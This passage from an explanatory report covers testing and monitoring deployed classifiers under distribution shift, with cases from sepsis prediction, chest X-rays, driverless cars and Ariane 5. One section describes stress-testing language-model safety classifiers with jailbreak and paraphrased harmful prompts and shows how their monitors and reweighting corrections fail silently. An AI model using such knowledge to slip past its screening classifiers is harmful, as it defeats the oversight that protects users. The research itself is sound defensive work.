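Differences in method also help explain the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures, perhaps more than distribution shift does. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing records and dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to that of US health authorities and discarded scores from after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that the two groups defined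 the onset and timing of sepsis differently.

So Epic had validated the model for recognising sepsis at about the time doctors recognised it, whereas hospitals wanted a warning before then. A later Michigan study found an AUROC of 0.62 for scores from before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.47 for scores from before the first sign of treatment, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Artificial intelligence prediction model demonstrates limited potential for early sepsis detection*. The model's inputs included antibiotics, which doctors order when they already suspect an infection, and this probably helps explain the result. Some X-ray classifiers have a similar weakness. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (Dombrowski, Prenner and Kainz, 2024) describes pneumonia models that relied on marks from the portable machines used in intensive care.

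Epic responded to the 2021 study by saying that a higher threshold would suit attending physicians and nurses, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. With a higher threshold, the model would raise fewer false alarms but miss more cases. The AUROC would stay the same because it covers all thresholds.

A monitor would probably not have revealed the problem at Michigan. If the model was weak there from the start, comparing this month's patients with last month's would have shown no change. Comparing Michigan's patients with Epic's original data might have shown that the patients differed, but not that the definition of sepsis differed, because that is a concept shift.

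Other hospitals got very different results. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combines three studies of the model, with a total cohort of 922,754, and reports an AUROC of 0.65. Chance explains almost none of the variation between the results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside validations ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, so the best matched the top of Epic's range. A hospital could not know where in this range the model's performance would fall without testing it on its own patients.

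*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* compares the model's alerts three weeks before each health system's first COVID-19 case with those three weeks after. The share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%, while the number of patients fell by 35%.

Some of this rise could have occurred because healthier people stayed away. If 953 patients a day had still triggered alerts, and only other patients had stayed at home, the share would have risen to 14%. But the number of alerts also rose, to 1,363 a day. Some of the additional patients may have had sepsis caused by the virus, in which case the model was right about them. Others may only have had similar symptoms. Monitoring the alert rate would have revealed the change within a few weeks, but telling these explanations apart requires labels.

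### A version tuned on local records

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different kind of model, and each hospital can tune it on its own past records. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the updated model on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, using data from immediately after each system adopted it. All four systems had tuned the model beforehand.

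| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Patients with an alert who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

In this case the results supported the developer's figures. Michigan's result was just below Epic's range, and two of the others were above it. The first version, which ran silently on the same patients, did worse than the new version at every site, with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84. The new version also worked before doctors showed any sign of suspecting sepsis, with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.90.

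Even with a good AUROC, each hospital still had to choose its own threshold. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of cases and would have caught fewer with Emory's threshold of 37. The model also can't reliably score patients in their first hour without a blood count, so the researchers excluded those who already had sepsis by then. Counting these patients as missed lowers the share of Michigan's cases that the model caught from 60% to about 42%.

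The model's performance probably varied between sites partly because their patients differed. It did better where more patients already had sepsis when they arrived, and worse at the two large referral hospitals, where cases were more complex. MetroHealth's high AUROC is therefore weak evidence of how the model would perform at a hospital with patients like Michigan's.

This case supports the principle because hospitals used local labels before deployment and then got roughly the performance they expected. But it doesn't show that tuning was the reason, because every site tuned the model and Wong and colleagues could not measure how it would have performed untuned. They report that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version in August 2025, and more than 100 organisations were still using the first.

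### Chest X-rays during the pandemic

The pandemic also changed the X-rays that hospitals took. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied 239,235 chest X-rays that a Canadian hospital group took before and after COVID-19 emerged. They used a classifier that detects 14 conditions and a monitor that combines image features with the classifier's outputs.

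The monitor detected the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, although with a delay. But the classifier's AUROC, averaged over the 14 conditions, barely changed. A hospital that stopped using the classifier because of the alarm would have given up a tool that still worked by this measure.

An average over 14 conditions can hide a serious failure in one of them. If the AUROC for one condition fell from 0.85 to 0.57 and the others stayed the same, the average would fall by only 0.02. The average also can't reflect a new disease outside those 14. When Kore and colleagues artificially changed the share of patients from particular hospital sites, the overall scores moved by less than 3%, but scores for individual conditions were more likely to reveal the change.

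The monitor's sensitivity also varied in ways largely unrelated to harm. It detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but detected an increase in patients over 65 only when it reached 30%. With 4,000 images it detected a 40% increase in male patients, but with 500 it detected none of the increases Kore and colleagues tried. They point out that a small provider might need months to take 4,000 X-rays.

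A more recent experiment shows that an alarm can go off even when a classifier's outputs stay exactly the same. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) used two public X-ray classifiers that calculate their outputs as weighted sums of 1,024 internal numbers. Some changes to these numbers cancel out. For example, if an output is the sum of two numbers, raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1 leaves the output the same. The researchers made six such changes. A monitor of the internal numbers raised an alarm every time, while a monitor of the outputs never did.

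The researchers then altered the X-rays in 30 ways, for example by blurring them or changing the contrast. The monitor of the internal numbers raised an alarm for 97% of these changes, and the monitor of the outputs for 52%. They used labels to measure how much less accurate the classifiers' probabilities had become. Readings from the internal numbers predicted this damage no better than assuming average damage every time, and the change in the average output probability predicted it best. But when they measured damage by AUROC, a reading from the internal numbers predicted it best. A hospital therefore has to decide which kind of error matters to it before choosing a monitor.

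### Limits of the hospital evidence

These cases do not show how often classifiers fail in use, because hospitals and companies can choose not to collect labels or publish results. Wong and colleagues write that health systems commonly adopt sepsis tools without testing them internally. For Epic's own figures on the second version, they cite an online meeting with two people from the company. Researchers may also find failures of widely used models more interesting to write about than successes, while developers have an incentive to report successes. It is hard to know which tendency is stronger.

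The effect of a shift is also hard to separate from everything else that changed. Epic's test and the one at Michigan differed in their patients, years, definition of sepsis and choice of scores. The comparison of the two versions is cleaner because it used the same patients and the same definition. But the versions differed in both model type and local tuning, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

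A model in use can affect the labels. In the 2026 study, a patient counted as having a suspected infection if a doctor ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. If a false alarm leads a doctor to do both, and the patient has organ problems for another reason, the records will show sepsis and the false alarm will count as correct. A correct warning may also count as a false alarm if it leads to treatment that prevents sepsis. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new version arrived, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely. Running both versions without showing staff the alerts would have been a better test, but the hospitals relied on the alerts for patient care.

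Experiments can separate causes by changing one thing at a time, but the changes may differ from those that happen in practice. The next two studies, on classifiers for language models, have this limitation.

### Classifiers that screen language models

Companies that run language models often use a separate classifier to screen users' prompts and the models' answers for harmful content. Nobody labels each prompt as it arrives, so a company may not notice for days or weeks that the classifier has become less accurate.

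Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested a monitor for such changes on four classifiers. DeBERTa and Text-Moderation are small, while Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma are much larger. Each test began with 500 harmless prompts, followed by 300 examples of one of five kinds:

- paraphrased harmful prompts
- prompts in Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore
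- long texts made by placing harmful passages among harmless ones
- "jailbreak" prompts from public collections, which try to get a model to break its rules
- prompts with computer-generated endings

The monitor used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance to compare the classifier's latest 100 or 200 scores with its first scores. Leong counted a change as detected if the monitor raised an alarm after the change began and raised none on a parallel stream of harmless prompts. It met both conditions in 694 of 800 runs, or 86.8%. With the 100-score window, it took about 40 prompts on average to detect a change. The monitor eventually raised an alarm in every run, so the other 106 failed because of false alarms, not missed changes.

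As Leong stresses, the 86.8% figure measures how well the monitor detects a change in scores, not a loss of accuracy. The prompts were harmless before the change and mostly harmful after it, so a classifier that works well should give them very different scores. Suppose a perfect classifier gives every harmless prompt a score of 0.02 and every harmful one 0.98. Once the window is full of harmful prompts, the distance reaches its maximum of 1, although every output is right. If a classifier gave the harmful prompts 0.02 as well, it would be wrong about all of them, but the monitor would raise no alarm.

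The long texts, one of the five kinds, also did not test what they were meant to, because the software passed only the first 1,000 characters of each text to the classifiers. This cut off the harmful passage in 200 of the 300 long texts, so the classifiers scored only harmless text in those cases. The monitor still detected the change, presumably because the long texts differed from the earlier prompts in other ways.

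False alarms became much more common when harmless traffic was more varied. Leong tested this with DeBERTa alone, using 3,768 prompts that included ordinary chat, code, creative writing and longer conversations. The false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%, then fell to 2.6% after Leong reset the threshold using a representative sample of this traffic.

This adjustment needs no labels, but it treats whatever is in the sample as normal, so the monitor will not flag mistakes the classifier is already making on that traffic. Leong had also removed every prompt that DeBERTa scored as unsafe, including 62% of the creative-writing prompts. If those prompts were harmless, the classifier was wrong about most of the creative writing, which would be a far more serious problem than the false alarms. Checking whether they were harmless would require labels.

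### A correction that failed silently

Leong also tested having a system respond to an alarm by outputting a set of labels that should contain the right one 90% of the time, instead of a single label. To maintain this rate on new data, the system reweights the old labelled prompts. It estimates the weights by training another classifier to tell old prompts from new ones, using the internal numbers that the safety classifier computes for each prompt.

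For three of the four classifiers, this reweighting had almost no effect because every old prompt got the same weight. Each prompt was represented by between 768 and 4,096 internal numbers, and there were only a few hundred prompts, so the additional classifier could separate old from new perfectly. It found no similarity between the old prompts and the new ones, so every old prompt got the minimum weight of 0.1. The table shows, to the nearest percentage point, how often the sets contained the right label when the new data were paraphrased harmful prompts.

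| Classifier | Before the change | After it, without reweighting | After it, with reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 91% | 40% | 79% |
| Text-Moderation | 88% | 37% | 37% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 89% | 18% | 19% |
| ShieldGemma | 92% | 19% | 20% |

The system kept outputting sets of labels with no warning of this failure. A standard check would also have been misleading. Engineers often calculate how many equally weighted examples the reweighted data are equivalent to, and a high number usually means the estimate is stable. Here the number was the maximum, 300 out of 300, because the weights were all the same.

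On jailbreak prompts, reducing the internal numbers to 32 combinations before estimating the weights raised the share of sets with the right label from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard 3, and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. Leong did not measure whether the reduction would help with the other kinds of change.

The test was harder than the method was designed for. All the old labelled prompts were harmless and all the new ones were harmful, so the old data contained no examples of the class that the system now had to recognise. Reweighting is not guaranteed to work in that situation, even with perfect weights. The figures are therefore a poor guide to how much accuracy it would recover in ordinary use, but the collapse of the weights is a real fault that engineers can check for by inspecting the weights.

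### Confident errors after a model update

Some safety classifiers classify a text using its embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes to represent the text. If a company updates the language model, the embeddings change, and a classifier trained on the old ones may stop working.

In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) simulated a change in data for a classifier of toxic comments. They trained it on embeddings of online comments, half of them toxic, then added random noise to the embeddings of the test comments. The AUROC fell from at least 0.85 to about 0.5, and accuracy fell to 51.7%, barely better than chance. The classifier's average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of its wrong answers had a confidence above 0.8.

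An engineer who used average confidence to estimate accuracy would have expected 73%, which is 21 points too high. The drop in confidence might have led the engineer to investigate, and a monitor measuring the distance between old and new embeddings might well have raised an alarm. But neither would have shown that the classifier had become useless.

The simulation by Sahoo and colleagues may exaggerate how fragile these classifiers are. They describe noise of size 0.02 as turning an embedding by about one degree. But their formula for random noise adds noise of that size to each of the embedding's 896 or more numbers, and the whole embedding has a length of only 1. The combined noise has a length of about 0.6, enough to turn the embedding by roughly 30 degrees. They also warn in an appendix that real updates may change embeddings differently. Their experiment is good evidence that confidence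 can stay high while accuracy collapses, but it doesn't show that a typical update would cause this.

A company knows when it will update its model, so it can first run labelled comments through the new model and the existing classifier. A few hundred comments would be enough to reveal a fall to 52%.

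## What can be done when robustness was not validated?

If a classifier was deployed without a stress test, the most direct remedy is for its owners to label a few hundred examples of the new data. They can also limit what the classifier does, instead of labeling or in addition to it.

### Labelling a random sample

Suppose a car manufacturer randomly picks 100 of the pictures its cars took in a new country last month and has people label them. If the classifier was right on 90, its accuracy on all the pictures taken there last month is between about 83% and 94%, with 95% confidence. This holds for any kind of shift, including a concept shift. The table shows how the interval narrows with more labels.

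| Labelled pictures | Right answers | 95% interval for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 82.6% to 94.5% |
| 400 | 360 | 86.7% to 92.6% |
| 1,600 | 1,440 | 88.4% to 91.4% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 89.4% to 90.6% |

Halving the width of the confidence interval takes about four times as many labels. A manufacturer that requires 90% accuracy needs the whole interval to lie above 90%. If the true accuracy is 93%, the manufacturer needs about 700 labels for an 80% chance of getting such an interval.

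The sample has to be random. If engineers label only pictures from drives on which the driver overrode the system, their estimate of accuracy will probably be too low. If they throw out pictures that the labellers found hard to read, it will probably be too high.

Measuring accuracy on a rare class takes far more labels. If one picture in 1,000 shows a certain sign, engineers must label about 100,000 random pictures to get 100 of that sign. Labelling only the pictures that the classifier assigned to that class would take less work, but it would miss every such sign that the classifier mistook for something else. A map of where these signs stand would be a better way to find them.

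Rare, serious errors are even harder to measure. If engineers find no such error in *n* random pictures, they can be 95% confident that its rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that the classifier reads a limit of 30 as 80 in fewer than one picture in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 labelled pictures with no such error.

### Enough labels for every class

If a classifier outputs a set of possible labels, a user may want the set to contain the right one at least 90% of the time for every class. In an example from Han and colleagues, a classifier moved from clip art to photographs of the same kinds of object, and its sets contained the right label 98% of the time overall but only 19% of the time for the worst class. When they set a separate threshold for each class, still using old labels, the rate for the worst class rose to 86%. In a study of human movements recorded with a different sensor,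 the same method left the rate for the worst class near zero.

Han and colleagues also calculated how many new labels a guarantee for every class requires. The method gives each class a score for how badly it fits the input, and includes the class if the score is below a threshold. The most cautious finite threshold that *m* labelled examples can support is the largest of their *m* scores. It is too low only if all *m* examples come from the best-fitting 90% of the class, which has a probability of 0.9ᵐ. To be 95% confident in the thresholds for all 60 classes together, Han and colleagues require this probability to be at most 0.05/120 for each class. That takes 74 labels per class, or 4,440 in total. If a class has fewer than 74 labels, the method has to include it in every answer.

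For the 43 German signs, the same formula gives 71 labels per class. If one sign appears in one picture in 1,000, finding 71 examples of it would require labeling about 71,000 random pictures on average.

These numbers of labels are only enough to make the sets informative. With 79 labels per class, the sets were still 4.4 times as large as those from an ordinary method without the joint guarantee, and with 149 they were 2.3 times as large. A manufacturer needs far fewer labels if it only wants to know its average accuracy and doesn't need guaranteed sets for every class.

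### Tracking errors as labels arrive

Most manufacturers would want to repeat the check. If they test a fresh sample every month, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm is 46% after a year and 95% after five years, even if the classifier never gets worse. In *When Your Model Stops Working*, Farran (2026) points out that any test designed for a single sample will eventually raise a false alarm if people keep repeating it.

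*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) presents a test that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. Engineers use held-out labels to calculate an upper limit on the classifier's normal error rate. As labels arrive in use, they recalculate a lower limit on its average error rate so far, with a formula that allows for repeated checking. They raise an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper one by more than a chosen tolerance. The test allows labels to arrive late or in batches, and the data to keep changing.

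The test does not flag harmless shifts. On images of handwritten digits, Podkopaev and Ramdas found that blur and zigzag lines did not consistently harm a network, but moving the digits did. Moved digits are arguably the easiest for a person to read.

The guarantee makes the test less sensitive. With 1,000 held-out examples, the allowance for chance in the simulation was about 2.5 percentage points. If a classifier's held-out error is 10% and the tolerance is 5 points, the alarm level is then 17.5%, so a true error rate of 17% would probably never cause an alarm.

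Using the average error rate since deployment also delays alarms. Suppose a classifier has mislabelled 5% of 10,000 pictures, and its error rate then jumps to 25%. The average reaches 10% only after about 3,300 more labels. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests the current error rate. The method assumes that the label arrives after each prediction.

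The test works like a series of bets that the error rate is above an acceptable level ε. The stake starts at 1, and each labelled output multiplies it by

1 + λ(*z* − ε)

where *z* is 1 for an error and 0 for a right answer, and λ is the size of the bet. With ε = 10% and λ = 2, an error multiplies the stake by 2.8 and a right answer multiplies it by 0.8. If the true error rate is 10%, the average factor is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so the stake does not grow on average. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most one in 20, so engineers who raise an alarm at 20 have at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, however long they continue. If the error rate is 30% from the start, they need about 20 labels. If it is 15%, they need about 250, even with the best size of bet.

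This simple version is slow to detect a rise in errors after a long good period, because the stake shrinks during that period. After 100 labels at an error rate of 5%, a jump to 30% would typically take about 125 more labels to detect. Engineers can prevent this by resetting the stake to 1 whenever it falls below 1, but the chance of a false alarm then grows with time. To keep that chance below 5% over 10,000 labels, they would have to raise the alarm level from 20 to 200,000, and detecting the jump would take about 80 labels.

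Those labels may take a long time to collect. If people label one picture in 100, collecting 80 labels takes 8,000 pictures. Cao (2026), in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, proves that a rule which uses only earlier labels to choose when to label cannot avoid a substantial wait, because no new information arrives between labels. Cao instead proposes watching the unlabelled inputs and labelling intensively when they change, but raising an alarm only on the evidence of the labels.

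Cao tested this on a model that predicts income from US survey data, trained on California, where its error rate was 17.1%. The inputs from Washington DC and South Dakota differed from California's by similar amounts, but the error rate fell to 14.9% in DC and rose to 27.8% in South Dakota. With a budget of labels for 1% of inputs before any change, the input-triggered rule detected three harmful shifts after about 1,100 to 2,000 inputs on average. The best of three rules based only on earlier labels took about 3.5 times as long, and more than 12 times as long with a budget of 0.2%.

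In DC, however, the input-triggered rule requested more than 99% of the labels, although the model had improved. It also did badly when errors rose without any change in the inputs. On a second task, about travel times, it missed such a rise in all 500 runs of 200,000 inputs each with the 0.2% budget. A rule based on earlier labels missed it in two runs, and the two rules combined missed it in 49. Deciding when to label seems a better use for a distance monitor than judging accuracy, as long as the engineers also label some pictures when the monitor shows no change.

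### Making a few labels go further

Engineers can also combine a small labelled sample with many unlabelled inputs, using prediction-powered inference. Suppose a larger model labels 10,000 new pictures, and the classifier agrees with it on 92% of them. People also label 200 of these pictures, chosen at random. On those 200, the classifier agrees with the larger model 93% of the time but is right 88% of the time. Agreement overstates accuracy by 5 percentage points in this sample, so the corrected estimate for all the new pictures is 92% − 5% = 87%.

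The correction works on average even if the larger model is poor, provided that the 200 pictures come from the same distribution as the 10,000. But a poor model can make the estimate less precise. A common refinement gives the model's labels less weight if they are unreliable, but engineers have to judge their reliability from the same few true labels. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for data that follow a bell curve, this is better than using the true labels alone only if the correlation between the model's labels and the true ones exceeds 1/√(*n* − 2), where *n* is the number of true labels. That threshold is about 0.24 for 20 labels and 0.10 for 100.

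*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* applies the idea to Podkopaev and Ramdas's test. In one experiment, noise in photographs gradually increased, and each step supplied one labelled image and 15 unlabelled ones. The average error passed the limit at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with about step 800 for labels alone, a fairly small improvement. A monitor that used no labels never raised an alarm. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) describes another monitor that needs no labels, but its limit on false alarms depends on assumptions about the classifier's calibration that are hard to check.

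Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data*, used several classifiers for the same task to estimate accuracy better from very few labels. Their method learns which combinations of scores are typical of each class, then uses them to estimate the probable label of every unlabelled example. With 20 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled examples, its estimates of accuracy were off by 1.5 points on average over five two-class tasks. Estimates from labels alone were 5.6 times as far off with 20 labels, 3.0 times with 50 and 1.6 times with 100.

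This method also assumes that the labelled and unlabelled examples come from the same distribution, so 20 old German pictures would not work for Austria. Even 20 Austrian pictures might not be enough if all the classifiers confidently mistake a redesigned sign for the same other sign. The method would then probably count those errors as correct unless the sample included enough of them. An average error of 1.5 points on five tasks doesn't rule this out, so a manufacturer making a safety decision should prefer the interval from a larger random sample.

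### Limiting the classifier without new labels

While people label new data, or if nobody can, the manufacturer can restrict the classifier to conditions in which it has already passed a labelled test. A classifier tested only on German roads in dry daylight could switch off at the border, at dusk and in rain. This assumes that the car can detect those conditions by other means, such as a map, a clock and a rain sensor, and that the engineers have listed the conditions that matter. Those three checks would not detect a new sign design on a dry German road.

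The classifier can also abstain, giving no answer when its confidence is low. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) explains that this can leave ambiguous cases to human experts, but says that research has neglected covariate shift. Engineers normally choose the confidence threshold using old data, so it may not suit the new data.

In the earlier Average Thresholded Confidence example, the classifier was right on 96% of the validation pictures above its threshold. After the shift, that share was 87% if the balance held, but only 60% if the classifier made many confident errors. In both cases, it would abstain on a quarter of the pictures.

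*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) found that classifiers that can abstain became worse at separating easy inputs from hard ones as shifts became more severe, in experiments on artificial shifts and on tissue images from a new hospital system. Even a certified limit on errors among the accepted images, like those in *ShiftGuard*, applies only to data similar to the data used to set it.

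Abstaining also requires something else to take over. SafeML, for instance, hands control to a person when the distance is large. That person has to notice the request, have information the classifier lacks, and have time to act. At 100 km/h, a driver who takes five seconds to respond travels about 140 metres, by which time the car may have passed the sign.

A shift can also affect many cars at once, so their requests for help arrive together. If 1,000 cars each make one request an hour, and each request takes a person one minute, about 17 people can handle them. If a shift raises the rate to ten requests an hour per car, the company needs about 170 people.

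Something like this happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut turned off traffic lights across the city. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's driverless cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but sometimes request human confirmation first. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a backlog of requests delayed the responses, which added to the congestion. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) reports that cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo eventually paused the service and directed its cars to pull over.

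The trouble was with Waymo's fallback, which had worked in smaller power cuts. Waymo's account gives no indication that the cars misread the dark signals. Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now require some proof that the cars will handle an earthquake properly. A company that relies on handover should test it under the load that a widespread shift would cause.

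A simpler system can respond faster than a person. If the sign classifier abstains, the car could use the speed limit on its map, although this fails where roadworks have a temporary limit. A second classifier that uses the same camera is a weaker fallback, because snow on the lens would affect both.

### The next shift

A labelled sample measures accuracy only in the conditions in which its pictures were taken. Suppose the manufacturer labels 400 Austrian pictures from October and the classifier is right on 380, or 95%. In January, snow covers the signs in 30% of pictures, while the October sample had no snow. Even if accuracy on the other pictures is still exactly 95%, overall accuracy could be anywhere from 66.5% to 96.5%. The manufacturer would need new labels to find out. If those labels take a week to arrive, the cars read two million signs a day and the error rate has risen to 30%,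 the cars will misread about four million signs in the meantime.

A stress test on snowy pictures in October could have prevented this, so labelling pictures during use can't replace validation beforehand. But a stress test can't cover changes that nobody foresaw, and Timans and colleagues note that shifts in use can invalidate assurances made before deployment. The manufacturer therefore needs both validation before deployment and labelling during use. The engineers can also keep some of January's labelled pictures out of the training data for the next version of the classifier and use them in its stress test.

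## How do safety engineers and regulators apply the principle?

Safety engineers followed a version of the principle long before they used machine learning. They treat a program's measured failure rate as valid only for the pattern of use in which they measured it. This pattern, called the operational profile, describes what kinds of input the program receives and how often each occurs.

Suppose a program fails on one in 10,000 requests of type A and on one in 100 of type B. If 99% of requests are of type A, it fails about once in 5,000 requests. If a new customer sends equal numbers of both, the same program fails about once in 200. Machine-learning researchers call this change in the mix of requests a covariate shift.

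Engineers therefore try to test programs the way customers will use them. *Application of Software Reliability Modeling to Product Quality and Test Process* (1990) describes a large industrial system that engineers tested according to its operational profile. Its reliability in a beta test, a trial before general release, still differed from what they expected, which the paper attributes to a different operational profile. The National Academies' *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1999) treats software testing as sampling from all possible scenarios of use, with each scenario represented as often as it really occurs. If engineers leave a scenario out of their description of use, no sample will include it.

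### The first Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course about 37 seconds into its flight, broke up and exploded. According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the cause was guidance software practically the same as the software that had worked well on Ariane 4.

The rocket had two units for measuring its orientation and movement, one active and one in reserve, with identical hardware and software. The software converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity into a 16-bit format, which holds whole numbers only up to 32,767. Ariane 5 had a much higher horizontal velocity early in its flight than Ariane 4, so the number no longer fitted. The reserve unit shut down, and the active unit followed a fraction of a second later. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The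 computer swivelled the engine nozzles as far as they would go, and the rocket turned so sharply that the air tore it apart.

The calculation that failed served no purpose after lift-off. On earlier Ariane rockets it continued for about 40 seconds of flight so that controllers could quickly restart an interrupted countdown, which they did once, in 1989. Ariane 5 did not need this feature. The Board presumed that engineers had kept it because they thought it unwise to change software that worked well on Ariane 4.

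Engineers had looked for conversions that might fail and found seven variables at risk. They protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected, including the one that failed, because they believed physical limits or a large safety margin made failure impossible. The Board found no evidence that anyone had checked these three against Ariane 5's trajectory, which the project partners had agreed to leave out of the unit's specification. The supplier tested the unit rigorously for environmental factors, even beyond what Ariane 5 would need, but nobody tested it with the new countdown and trajectory.

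Such a test could have been done on the ground, with a turntable and simulated acceleration signals, and the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board concluded that it would have exposed the failure. The project had also planned to include the real units in simulations of the whole flight, but dropped the idea in 1992. The Board saw "a definite risk" in assuming that use on Ariane 4 had validated the unit. In ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations*, it advised testing as much of the real equipment as possible, with realistic input data, before any mission.

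The unit's good record on Ariane 4 resembles a classifier's ordinary test score, since both describe performance under the old conditions. The accident also shows how a monitor and a fallback can fail. The software detected the error, but its only response was to shut the unit down and rely on the other one. This is sensible for a random hardware fault, but both units had the same design flaw. A second sign classifier trained on the same pictures would be a poor backup for the same reason.

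By comparing the planned trajectory with the software, Ariane's engineers could have calculated that the number would exceed 32,767. Engineers who work with classifiers have to test them in fog, because there is no known fog density at which a classifier stops recognising signs.

### A safety case for a sign classifier

The Board also criticised the unit's specification for not stating the limits within which the software worked, and wanted such a statement to be mandatory for every mission-critical device. For automated vehicles, the operational design domain now states these limits, for example the countries, kinds of road and weather in which a system may be used.

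The domain forms part of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes how engineers build one. They start with safety requirements for the whole system, then work out how each machine-learning component's mistakes could cause harm and use this to set requirements for the component. Independent testers then check the trained model against those requirements, using data that were not available for training. Someone has to approve the safety case before deployment, and its owners have to keep it up to date while the system is in use.

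Staying within the operational design domain does not guarantee that the classifier has learned what it needs. Hodge and colleagues use the example of a car built for Europe. Unlike a Chinese sign, a rare European sign is inside the car's domain, but the classifier may still fail to recognise it because few training images showed it. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* similarly notes that the limits engineers set for a whole system, such as a range of speeds or weather conditions, do not always match the limits of the data.

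Suppose a manufacturer wants its cars to follow speed-limit signs on German roads by day, in clear weather and in fog with visibility of at least 100 metres. The main hazard is that a car adopts a limit that is too high. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the manufacturer allows this error on at most 0.5% of signs, although a real requirement would probably be much stricter. The safety case could rest on four claims.

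| Claim | Evidence | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Under the stated conditions, the classifier makes few enough dangerous errors | An ordinary test for clear weather and a stress test for fog (validated robustness) | The error rate in fog could be anything up to 100% |
| The car detects when it leaves these conditions | Tests of the monitor, including the map, clock and visibility sensor | The car continues to rely on the classifier in dense fog |
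| The car can then drive safely without the classifier | Tests of the fallback, such as using the speed limits on a map | An alarm does not protect anyone |
| The other claims remain true during use | Labelled samples from the road, and news of changes to signs | The safety case goes out of date unnoticed |

Suppose that 10% of the signs are in fog within the stated limits. Tests show that the car adopts too high a limit for at most 0.2% of signs in clear weather and 2% in fog. The overall rate is then at most

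0.9 × 0.2% + 0.1 × 2% = 0.38%

which meets the requirement. The monitor and the fallback are still necessary for denser fog, which the stress test did not cover.

Now suppose that nobody ran the test in fog. The engineers have no evidence that the error rate in fog is below 100%, so the overall rate could be more than 10%. They might try to make up for this with a monitor that detects fog 95% of the time and switches to the map, which shows too high a limit for 1% of signs. The overall rate is then at most

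0.9 × 0.2% + 0.1 × (0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 100%) = 0.775%

The monitor greatly reduces the possible harm, but the manufacturer still can't show that the car meets the requirement. For that, the monitor would have to detect fog about 98% of the time.

To be 95% confident that the monitor achieves that detection rate, the engineers would have to test it on about 135 foggy pictures without a miss. If they labelled the signs in those pictures, they could test the classifier itself, which takes fewer pictures in this example. The car meets the requirement if the classifier's error rate in fog is below 3.2%, and about 93 foggy pictures without a dangerous error would show that with the same confidence.

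The classifier is very unlikely to be wrong about every foggy sign. But without a test in fog, the engineers would have to guess how far below 100% its error rate is, and a safety case shouldn't depend on such a guess.

### Calculating the risk

The fog calculation divides use into two conditions, measures the error rate in each and weights it by how often the condition occurs. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, apply the same idea to thousands of small regions. Their method has four steps:

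1. Divide the range of possible inputs into cells so small that all inputs in a cell should have the same right label.
2. Use data from the application to estimate how often an input falls into each cell. These data do not need labels.
3. Generate random inputs in each cell and count how often the classifier gets them wrong.
4. Multiply each cell's error rate by its share of the inputs, and add up the results.

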